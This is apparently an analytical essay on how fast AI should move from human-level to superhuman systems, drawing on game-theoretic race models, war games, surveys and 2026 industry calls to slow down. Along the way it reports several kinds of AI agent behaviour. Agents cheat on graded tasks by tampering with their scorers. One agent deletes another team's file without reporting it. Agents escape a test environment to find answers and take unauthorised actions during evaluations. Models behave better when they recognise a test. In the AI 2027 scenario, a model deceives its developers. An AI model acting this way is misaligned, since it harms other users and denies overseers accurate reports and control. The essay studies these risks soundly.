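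In an interview that Wiblin recorded in July 2026, Ord said that self-improvement would probably not set off an intelligence explosion and that human-level AI could easily be more than a decade away, though he still took the possibility of an explosion seriously. In his paper, he argues that slower growth could be dangerous too. If AI made research ten times as fast, fifteen years of progress would take eighteen months. Society would have less chance to learn from moderately capable systems, and a developer a few months ahead of a rival would have a larger lead in capability. If AI did most of the research, one badly aligned system could also corrupt all its successors, and advancing in small steps would then give much less protection.

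Measurements may not give much warning. If an AI's ability rose by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, its growth would look explosive, but ability would never become infinite if that pattern continued. Ord argues that no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out singular growth, because the outcome depends on what happens later. Epoch, for example, found that two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fitted its data best overall, but several accelerating curves also fitted well on each measure. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the time between successive systems was shrinking.

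### How often AI agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched on 1 December 2026, gives some idea of how well safety work is keeping up. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by interfering with the program that scores them or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

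Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. The table combines results from its tracker with others from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
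| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

More capable models do not cheat more in this test. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 lead Epoch's index, and both are among the models that cheat least. Cheating rates differ widely between models, even from the same company, which suggests that cheating depends heavily on how developers train their models. This is encouraging, because a developer can have a very capable model that rarely cheats.

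Even rare cheating may be too much. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of its tasks has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in a hundred tasks, and one that cheats in 4.1% is almost certain to. A slow transition is also of limited use if one careful company solves the problem but people can choose a competitor's model that cheats in half its tasks.

Gray Swan's results cover a single moment, so they do not show whether cheating is becoming rarer. Other events of 2026 give a rough idea of how developers respond to warnings. InternetUA reported that in July a group of OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that agents using the two companies' models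 had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. By December, OpenAI's newest model had the lowest cheating rate of the 20 models. OpenAI may have learned from the summer's failures, although nobody has published results for the July agents on the same test. Neither company stopped releasing stronger models in the meantime.

InternetUA also mentions Anthropic research, published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. If that holds generally, cheating on small tasks is a useful early warning, and developers have good reason to fix it while the consequences are still minor.

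### Days or weeks for outside testers

A longer interval gives people more time to test each system only if developers use the extra time for testing. Brundage found that the reports companies published with new models in 2025 typically described outside testing that lasted from a few days to a few weeks. Two years earlier, companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months.

Companies may have become better at testing. Brundage accepts that this explains part of the change, but argues that companies that test better should also fix more known problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o because it flattered users too much, and programmers found that widely available coding systems, including Anthropic's, cheated on their tasks. Brundage blames competition for the rest of the change. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their 2025 safety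 policies that they might relax their safeguards if other companies did.

His evidence is more than a year old and covers only how long the tests lasted. A few weeks of good testing with modern tools could find more than several months of the testing that companies did in 2023. But in early 2026, a new model set a record about every six weeks. At that pace, roughly four better models would come out while a company tested its own for six months, and few companies would choose to wait that long.

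So a longer interval might not give developers more time to test each model. If competition stayed as fierce for fifteen years, they might release a very large number of models and test each for only a few weeks. The public would still find some faults by using them, as it did with GPT-4o, and each model would probably be only a little stronger than the last. Both would help, but much less than fifteen years of careful testing.

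### Testing AI that is better than its testers

All these results come from systems that people can still check. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to look for cheating in its evaluations. This monitor reads a full record of the tested system's reasoning and actions. Researchers compare its findings with cases of cheating that people have identified by hand to find out how much it misses. It may still miss some cases, so they treat their results as lower limits on the amount of cheating.

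This check might fail with superhuman AI. If a system could cheat in ways that no person would recognise, researchers would have no reliable set of examples to test the monitor against. They could still watch for cruder cheating, but a result of zero would no longer mean much.

Rendall and colleagues noted that frontier systems can recognise tests. This is already a problem, because a low cheating rate could partly mean that a model behaves better when tested than it does at work. Brundage makes a related point about training. It is becoming easier to build systems that know what people want, but making sure that they care is harder. A more capable system is better at working out what its testers hope to see, so a good test result is weaker evidence about it than about a simpler system.

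Bad results are more informative than good ones. If the companies could not stop their agents from breaking rules in the summer of 2026, there is little reason to expect them to manage it with much stronger agents built in a hurry. Current systems therefore give better evidence that control takes work than that the work will succeed. They also cannot show how much time is enough. Bostrom's best pause of a little over a year depended on his assumption that safety work would advance in a burst once human-level AI was available, and nobody has yet been able to observe this.

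### Institutions at ten times the speed

Even if developers solved alignment, people would still have to decide what to do with superhuman AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that they would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they had needed to decide within 24 hours.

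If everything sped up equally, history would just take less time, but people do not think or persuade each other ten times as fast when their machines work ten times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare living through a decade with a century's worth of progress to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Many institutions also follow fixed timetables. The American drug regulator must announce a meeting of its advisers at least 15 days in advance, and its meeting on the Pfizer vaccine for Covid-19 took place almost a month after the trial results came out. At ten times the speed, as much progress would happen during 15 days' notice as happens in five months now.

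MacAskill and Moorhouse think superhuman AI advisers might help a great deal, but that the speed of human thought and institutions' timetables would still slow down good decisions. They do not claim that fast progress would be worse than slow progress overall. People could leave some problems, though not all, for superhuman AI to solve. A government could also prepare, for example by removing rules that would stop its officials from using good AI tools. This would make a short interval easier to manage, but governments would have to act before they could see exactly what they were preparing for.

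Some decisions cannot wait for better advice, because the chance to make them disappears. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of an agreement to share power after human-level AI arrives, which they think is feasible only if people work on it beforehand. While several countries think they might win the race, each has a reason to sign in case it loses, but a country that already has superhuman AI has much less reason to do so. A longer transition would give negotiators more time, but they would still have to finish before the winner was obvious.

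## War games, written scenarios and opinion surveys

Nobody can observe how rivals close to superhuman AI would bargain, so several organisations have run war games in which officials and experts play presidents, ministers and company heads. Forecasters have written stories about how the transition might unfold, and pollsters have asked researchers and the public about the pace of AI.

### Playing the transition

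Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game designed to teach decision-makers about an AI race. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. How fast AI advances depends largely on what the teams choose to develop.

In 2024 the game's facilitators described what they had learned from 43 games over four years. Racing made the simulated world less stable. Teams often reached international agreements, but these were fragile, and a theft of AI technology or an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. The facilitators thought cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Their account describes recurring patterns, so it is a poor guide to how often a real race would end in war or agreement. Because facilitators also have to decide what happens when a team tries something the rules don't cover, some of the results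 reflect their own beliefs about AI.

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are shorter and more tightly scripted. According to Girven, the team ran 52 two-hour sessions in about a year, each using one of nine crises. The players were policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders, who together spent more than 1,400 hours playing, which works out to roughly 13 or 14 people per session. Players act as the president's senior national security advisers, who hear options from their staff and recommend what the United States should do. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one crisis, called Robot Insurgency.

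In these exercises, RAND chooses the crisis beforehand, including how far AI has advanced. The session ends with advice to the president. All the participants play the American side, so nobody plays China's response, and the exercise can't end in a war or a treaty. It can still show what officials would want to know in a crisis and which options they would reject.

The same is true of three exercises described by Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. The exercises took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France, and in each one 15 to 20 senior officials played members of their country's cabinet. Officials like these would have to handle a real crisis, but at most 60 took part.

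The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, has a game in which one player acts as the AI and draws its goals at random. These may be loyal to people, hostile to them or a mixture. One person who played two versions described opposite results. In the first, a competent American government that feared catastrophe led an international agreement to pause AI, and the humans won easily. In the second, the competent government that feared catastrophe was China's, and it would accept neither a catastrophe nor American dominance. The AI systems won easily, which the player thought was because China had much less leverage than the United States.

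Two games are very weak evidence, but the contrast is plausible. A country in the lead can slow down and offer its rivals something in return, while a country behind has to persuade or force the leader to stop. Whether rivals can go slowly together (premise G5) may therefore depend most on the leading country's attitude.

### Why the games say little about speed

The two versions of the AI Futures game differed in who wanted to slow down, not in how fast AI would otherwise improve. RAND's nine crises differ in many ways at once. In Intelligence Rising, the teams influence the pace themselves, so a game in which AI advances quickly may also have unusually aggressive players, and either could be the cause if it ends in war.

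A proper test would run the same game many times, with a short interval between human-level and superhuman AI in half the sessions and a long one in the rest. Suppose 50% of the short-interval games ended in war and 30% of the long-interval games did. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 93 games of each kind, or 186 in total. Intelligence Rising's 43 games, RAND's 52 sessions and the 25 or so exercises that the AI Futures Project drew on for its best-known scenario add up to only about 120, and they did not all use the same game.

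Even that experiment would compress a fifteen-year transition into one afternoon. The players would have only that afternoon to get used to one another, so the game may miss much of the benefit of going slowly. It may also miss some of the danger, because no player would lose an election halfway through and be replaced by someone who wants to abandon the treaty.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

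*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the AI Futures Project's month-by-month story of how the transition might go. More than 100 people commented on drafts. The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, which announces in July 2027 that it has reached AGI. By the autumn, a newer system called Agent-4 is doing much of the company's research. In October somebody leaks a memo warning that Agent-4 may be working against its developers, and a committee of company and government leaders has to decide whether to keep using it, with China's best project only a few months behind.

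The story then splits. In the faster ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 and not to people. OpenBrain has superintelligence by about the end of 2027, and an arms race with China follows. The two countries make peace in 2029, but their AI systems have arranged the deal for the systems' own benefit. In 2030 the AI systems wipe out humanity with biological weapons.

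In the slower ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, and researchers establish that it has been deceiving them. OpenBrain goes back to an older system and builds new ones whose reasoning people can read. By the spring of 2028, it has a superintelligence that does what its developers want.

Counting from July 2027, the transition takes about six months in the faster ending and nine or ten in the slower one, so the story doesn't cover anything like a three-year or fifteen-year transition. The story is about whether people stop to look for a fault when they have reason to suspect one, and whether they can then fix it quickly. Kokotajlo and colleagues decided that they could. OpenBrain would have lost its lead if the repair had taken three years, which is many times longer than that lead.

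The slower ending also depends on convenient assumptions about rivals. The American government transfers most of the computing power of OpenBrain's domestic competitors to OpenBrain, which lets it be more careful and still stay ahead of China. China doesn't start a war in the meantime, and it agrees to a treaty in 2028. But China's own AI secretly betrays the Chinese government in the negotiations, leaving the United States largely in control of the world. If Chinese leaders saw this coming, they would have the motive for preventive attack that bargaining theory describes, so the ending is peaceful partly because they don't see it in time.

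Poor countries hardly appear in the story. In the slower ending, basic incomes and foreign aid eliminate poverty even in developing countries within about two years of superhuman AI. This assumes that benefits spread rapidly, as in premise F4, and that rich countries show a generosity Goertzel thought they never would. A reader who doubts either assumption could accept the rest of the story and still expect hostility between rich and poor countries.

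Kokotajlo and colleagues called the scenario a best guess and did not recommend either ending. They have also revised their dates. By the time they published it, Daniel Kokotajlo already considered 2028 a better central estimate than 2027, and by late 2025 he had moved to around 2030. The rapid progress of 2026 makes that later estimate look less justified. Moving the arrival date by a few years would not show which ending was more likely.

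The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, deliberately varied the pace of AI progress across a set of scenarios, along with how concentrated advanced AI development was. In one scenario, The Plateau, a shortage of data holds AI back, and models in 2026 still make mistakes in basic reasoning. Real models passed that point long ago. The scenario was more accurate in its prediction that AI agents would game the programs that check their work.

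As progress slows in The Plateau, developers turn to smaller, cheaper models that run locally and suit particular languages and communities, a shift that *AI 2027* leaves out. Such models could do more for a farmer in Malawi than one that sets another record on a mathematics test. But The Plateau assumes both the slowdown and its consequences. A real slowdown might instead lead companies to cut their spending on languages that bring in little money.

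### What AI researchers prefer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on what experts want. In October 2023, the team surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. One question was what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future.

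| Preferred rate of progress | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

Among respondents, 38.4% preferred faster progress and 34.7% slower, but about three times as many wanted much faster progress as wanted much slower. "Current speed" meant the speed of late 2023, so someone who was content with that might find today's pace too fast.

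In this question, researchers were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This removes one of the main objections to slowing down, the fear of falling behind a rival. A researcher could truthfully answer "somewhat slower" and still oppose an American slowdown that China didn't join. The answers are therefore more relevant to the choice facing Bostrom's single decision-maker than to that of a government in a race. They also concern the five years up to 2028, which may not include any of the transition interval.

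Grace and colleagues did ask researchers to forecast the interval itself. They defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people within two years of that point, and a 60% chance within thirty years. Most of these researchers seem to have found a fifteen-year interval more plausible than a six-month one. The interval would be longer if it were counted from a less demanding starting point, such as AI that merely matches capable people at most intellectual work.

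The median answers to such questions had hardly changed since a similar survey in 2016, so ChatGPT's arrival did not persuade researchers that the transition from human-level to superhuman AI would be quick. But they have been poor forecasters. In 2023 they gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. Within about three years, AI was proving conjectures that had been open for decades.

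Small changes in wording also had a large effect. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would outperform people at all tasks, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about all occupations, which should mean nearly the same thing, the date was 2116. Rewording a question about pace could therefore easily reverse a small majority.

Only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part. The team looked for signs that the low response rate had distorted the results and found none that would matter much.

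Respondents agreed more about inequality, with 71% thinking that AI's potential to worsen it deserved substantial or extreme concern. That worry is close to the poverty argument for a short interval, but it evidently didn't lead them to agree on a speed.

### Do people in poorer countries want AI sooner?

The American public is much less divided than the researchers. In an Economist/YouGov poll reported in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), 71% said AI development was moving too fast.

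Bostrom claims that poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch of superintelligence, which suggests that poorer countries would be more enthusiastic. Most of the large international polls of 2025 and 2026 test this only indirectly, because they mainly measure trust, worry and expected benefits, and someone can trust AI without wanting it to advance faster.

Survey findings on trust roughly fit Bostrom's claim. The United Nations Development Programme surveyed more than 21,000 people in 21 countries. According to The Star's *Study* (2025), more than six in ten people in developing countries, and 83% in China, had faith that AI systems serve society's best interests, while people in rich countries were more sceptical. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* likewise reports that people in emerging economies are more accepting of AI and more likely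 to think its benefits outweigh its risks. Differences in age and education don't explain the gap.

But not all "emerging" countries are poor. The pattern was strongest in China, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the last two are richer than several of the countries that the school counts as advanced. Optimism might have more to do with recent economic growth, or with a government that promotes AI, than with how much people have to gain from superintelligence.

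Concern about AI also doesn't closely match national income in Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). New Space Economy reports that 50% of Americans and 19% of Indians were more concerned than excited about AI, which fits the expectation that concern is higher in richer countries. But the figure was 48% in Brazil and only 16% in South Korea, which is far richer.

People's reasons for optimism matter too. Stuff describes a 2026 survey of 1,864 people aged 18 to 35 in low- and middle-income countries, in which nearly 80% expected AI to improve education. The text-message tutor in Ghana shows that better teaching doesn't require superhuman AI. Bostrom's argument was about longer lives, but a parent who wants a good tutor this year has no particular reason to want the step to superintelligence to take six months instead of three years.

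Many of these people have little experience of AI. In the countries that scored lowest on the UN's index of health, education and income, only 14.4% had used AI for health, education or work in the previous month, according to Tech Brew's *UN report finds gaps in global AI use and attitudes* (2025). Attitudes may change as people use AI more or start to lose work to it. Nervousness about AI rose most sharply in India, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Worldwide, the share of people who thought AI products did more good than harm rose, but so did the share who said the products made them nervous.

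GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British firm Public First. Seven of the countries were emerging economies, including India, Nigeria and Vietnam. Just over a third of respondents placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and geopolitical rivalry. They could have been worried that AI will arrive too fast, or that other countries will get it before theirs does.

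Some experts who work on AI in poorer countries do want it to slow down. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Rachel Adams, who runs the Global Centre on AI Governance, said she didn't see why the technology couldn't slow down and asked whose idea of the pace everyone was listening to (Devex, *The Global South demands a voice on AI at India summit*, 2026). She is one person and no more representative of the world's poor than Goertzel, but her view shows that concern for poor countries can lead people to support a slowdown or oppose one.

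### Who the pollsters reach

The way pollsters recruit people in poorer countries can overstate enthusiasm for AI. For a survey commissioned by Google, Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 1,000 adults in each of 21 countries, including India and Nigeria, entirely online. Some were recruited while browsing other websites, a method called river sampling. A third of people in the Global South have no internet access, so they could not take part. They are likely to be poorer, older and more rural than the respondents, and they include many of the people the poverty argument is about.

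Pew avoided this problem by interviewing nationally representative samples in person in India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and several other countries. Its results for those countries deserve more weight than an online panel's. But even in a good sample, people may understand the same question differently. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho explain that a question about AI that is clear in one country may confuse people in another, because awareness and use of AI vary so much.

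None of the countries in the Pew, Ipsos or Public First surveys is a low-income country by the World Bank's definition. India, Kenya and Nigeria are all one income category higher. The surveys therefore include nobody from Malawi, Chad or the Central African Republic, where people would have the least protection during a long transition and might wait longest for the benefits of a short one. Gallup is asking about AI in more than 140 countries in 2026, which should include some of the poorest. But testing Bostrom's claim would require asking people in those countries how fast they want AI to advance and how much risk they would accept.

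## Attempts to slow the frontier and share the gains

Slowing development of the most advanced AI systems while existing ones spread quickly might satisfy both a parent who wants a good AI tutor this year and a researcher who fears superhuman AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement of roughly this kind. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, while people would keep access to today's safe applications.

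Unlike spreading existing AI, slowing the frontier requires rivals to agree, and they may fail to slow down even if both want to.

### Why both sides might race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models the race as a game between two countries. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. One of them is certain to reach AGI first. The winner receives a payoff of A, and the other country receives a smaller payoff, B. If both choose the same pace, they have equal chances of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of winning is x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse and war.

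| | Country 2 keeps the baseline pace | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 keeps the baseline pace | Each gets 0.5A + 0.5B | Country 1 gets xA + (1 − x)B − c; Country 2 gets (1 − x)A + xB − c |
| Country 1 accelerates | Country 1 gets (1 − x)A + xB − c; Country 2 gets xA + (1 − x)B − c | Each gets 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Suppose A is 10, B is 2, x is 0.25 and c is 1. With Country 1's payoff first, the table becomes:

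| | Country 2 keeps the baseline pace | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 keeps the baseline pace | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If Country 2 goes slowly, Country 1 does better by accelerating (7 instead of 6). If Country 2 accelerates, Country 1 again does better by accelerating (5 instead of 3). Country 2 reasons the same way, so each ends up with 5 when both could have had 6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises here whenever:

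(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left-hand side, which is 2 in the example, is what a country gains by racing against a slow rival. If c were 3, that gain would no longer exceed c, and two countries going slowly would have no reason to start racing. But a country that expected its rival to race would still race, since it would get 3 by racing and 1 by going slowly. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and its outcome depends on trust.

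In their model, that second danger remains however high c is, because the cost is assumed to be the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Once a rival is racing, a country that holds back is no safer and falls behind. Governments in the model also control their companies, agree about the risks and face no danger at the baseline pace.

Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in every round until one of them reaches AGI. Meanwhile they earn income from the AI they already have. Let p be the probability that a round passes without AGI, C a country's income per round when both go slowly, and F its income when it alone accelerates. If each country keeps to one strategy throughout, both can go slowly as long as:

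((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

The same reasoning applies to the step from human-level to superhuman AI. Suppose a round lasts six months and the other numbers are those of the first example. If the transition takes three years on average, going slowly is worthwhile if it earns a country just 0.2 more per round than racing. If the transition takes fifteen years, 0.03 is enough. If superhuman AI arrives in the first round, the countries have no income to weigh against the prize, so they face the one-off dilemma again. A slow transition is therefore easier to keep slow. Going slowly might well earn more if racing took chips and engineers away from putting existing AI to use, and in that case spreading AI would help to slow the frontier.

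Two sides can also keep an agreement by each threatening to race forever if the other cheats, but only if nobody knows which round will be the last. If both sides knew, neither would have anything to lose by racing in that round. The threat would then deter nobody in the round before it, and so on back to the first round.

### When catastrophe threatens both sides

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which the danger depends on how careful the winner is, so a country that holds back can lower the risk even if its rival doesn't. Winning safely is worth 1. In the harshest version of the game, losing safely is worth 0, and both sides get −C if the winner loses control of its AI. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, and a winner that paused has none. A country that pauses can still reach superhuman AI, so pausing in this model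 resembles a slow, careful transition more than a ban.

A country should answer a pause with a pause if:

C ≥ (W / (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−b)) × (rival's chance of winning) − 1

It should pause even against a racing rival if:

C ≥ (sW / (1 − s)) × (e^b − 1) × (rival's chance of winning) − 1

Here W is the winner's advantage (1 in the harshest version), s is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85), and the rival's chance is its chance of winning if both sides make the same choice. The constant b measures how much racing helps. With b at 1.5, one of the settings the paper uses, racing while an equal rival pauses raises a side's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

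At even chances, the two thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. The table compares two equal countries with a pair whose leader would win 90% of the time.

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Even chances | Leader has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Leader pauses, laggard races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause |
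| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

A clear leader can be careful because it will probably win anyway. The laggard has only a 10% chance of winning if both pause, but racing while the leader holds back raises that to about 33%. At a cost of 2, the laggard chooses to race.

The 15% risk from racing matters a good deal, and it comes from surveys of AI researchers, who have been poor forecasters. If the risk were 5%, the cost would have to be at least 2.9, rather than 1.6, before two equal countries could both agree to pause. Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to be harder with more competitors, and they leave out the harm from the pause itself, such as the deaths that Bostrom counts.

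They point out that governments act on the harm they perceive from a catastrophe, and argue that this perceived harm is rising. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park and President Biden's executive order on AI safety that year. But Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in 2025, so official concern has not risen steadily.

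Sabotage is the main danger in Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND. The United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but in the basic game each does best by sabotaging the other. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the outcome worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model also includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

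Repetition can help cooperation in Abraham and colleagues' game but hurts it in Root's, perhaps because each new round of Root's game is another opportunity for sabotage. So a longer transition does not produce cooperation by itself. In all three models, fear of a shared disaster makes restraint more attractive, but a government that thinks the disaster unlikely will keep racing.

### Stability without a slowdown

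Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose keeping the peace through the threat of sabotage, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence could expect its rivals to disable the project by hacking it or, if necessary, bombing it. They compare this with the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War.

Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the comparison with Cold War deterrence fails. That deterrence depended on each side's ability to retaliate, whereas this scheme depends on a standing threat to strike first. He doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Neither would know when to attack, because no obvious threshold separates ordinary progress from a bid for dominance, and each would watch the other with near paranoia.

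Mazarr suggests that both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and cooperate against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Since neither would fully trust such a promise, he says the United States should also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep up its own investment and, most importantly, make its data centres and essential services harder to knock out.

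His argument depends on superintelligence arriving in many small steps, and unevenly across fields, so that no side gains complete superiority all at once. He expects a series of smaller emergencies, such as criminals misusing AI or systems slipping out of control. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was one such emergency. But if the transition took six months, the steps might come too quickly for his promises and precautions to calm anyone.

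Mazarr calls for restraint in attacking much more than for restraint in developing AI. A country that keeps investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind looks to other countries very much like one that is racing.

Frelinger and Mueller explicitly do not try to change the pace of AI development. Their Rideout strategy is meant to work whatever course that development takes. Besides protecting the AI industry, they want the United States to develop ways to counter an enemy's fast-changing AI weapons, so that it could survive a period when a rival was ahead. In the RAND game, this narrows the gap between A and B. A country that can tolerate coming second has less reason to race, but Rideout would do little about an accident that harmed everybody.

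### What inspectors would have to measure

In the first numerical example, a country that secretly accelerates gets 7 instead of 6. If its rival catches it early enough to race on equal terms, each gets 5. Cheating is then no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught is above 50%. That is not an impossible standard, but the inspectors have to be quick. If they took three months to notice, the cheater would have covered half of a six-month transition, a twelfth of a three-year transition, or a sixtieth of a fifteen-year one.

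Chips are the easiest thing to check. Inspectors could count them, find the large data centres and measure how much power they draw. Inspectors would also need to know whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions, since the same chips can do both. A fixed limit on the computing power used for training would gradually restrict developers less. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing power needed to a third each year, then after three years a developer could stay within the limit and train a model that would have required 27 times as much computing power when the limit was set.

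Research is much harder to measure. An agreement to slow the move to superhuman AI would have to cover how much AI systems contribute to designing their successors, and most of that work happens in private code. Inspectors would need to see experiments, models used only internally, and how many AI agents work on research. Even then, they could observe the pace of research more easily than the safety of the resulting systems, because some systems behave better when they detect a test.

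The most concrete offer of such access came in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Under the plan described in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), they would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Unlike bank supervisors, though, the evaluators would be there at the company's invitation rather than on a regulator's authority, so the company could presumably ask them to leave.

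### Company leaders ask for a slowdown

Amodei gave two reasons for writing. He believed AI had been improving drastically faster since about that summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face break-in also alarmed him, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anybody or act coherently on their own. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models show the relevant faults, so he expected that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. This is similar to Bostrom's case for arriving early and pausing late, and the length is close to Bostrom's 1.3-year pause.

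Amodei's plan began with outside evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and finally those countries would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He did not propose to halt training, and he wanted the United States to keep its lead. Keeping that lead is a problem for the final step because, in Roussel and colleagues' model, the laggard has the least reason to pause, and a plan that preserves its rival's lead offers it little in return.

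Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the call the same day and promised to match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded favourably. That July, senior employees of several leading laboratories, who faced the prisoner's dilemma themselves, had already signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked governments to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI research.

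Six days after Amodei's essay, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development and so reduce the value of subscriptions. They accept that a company may slow down by itself and that companies may ask the government for rules, but they object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the leaders' public statements.

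The court will decide whether public replies to an essay amount to an agreement. Whatever it decides, the companies face a real difficulty, because the usual way out of a prisoner's dilemma is a binding agreement, and competition law exists partly to stop companies from binding themselves to hold back. Amodei had foreseen this and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety discussions. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption, and Trump dismissed the calls for regulation.

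Critics of the companies were suspicious too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that racing is dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing down. He doubts that the industry should police itself. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and argue that safety talks can go ahead without one.

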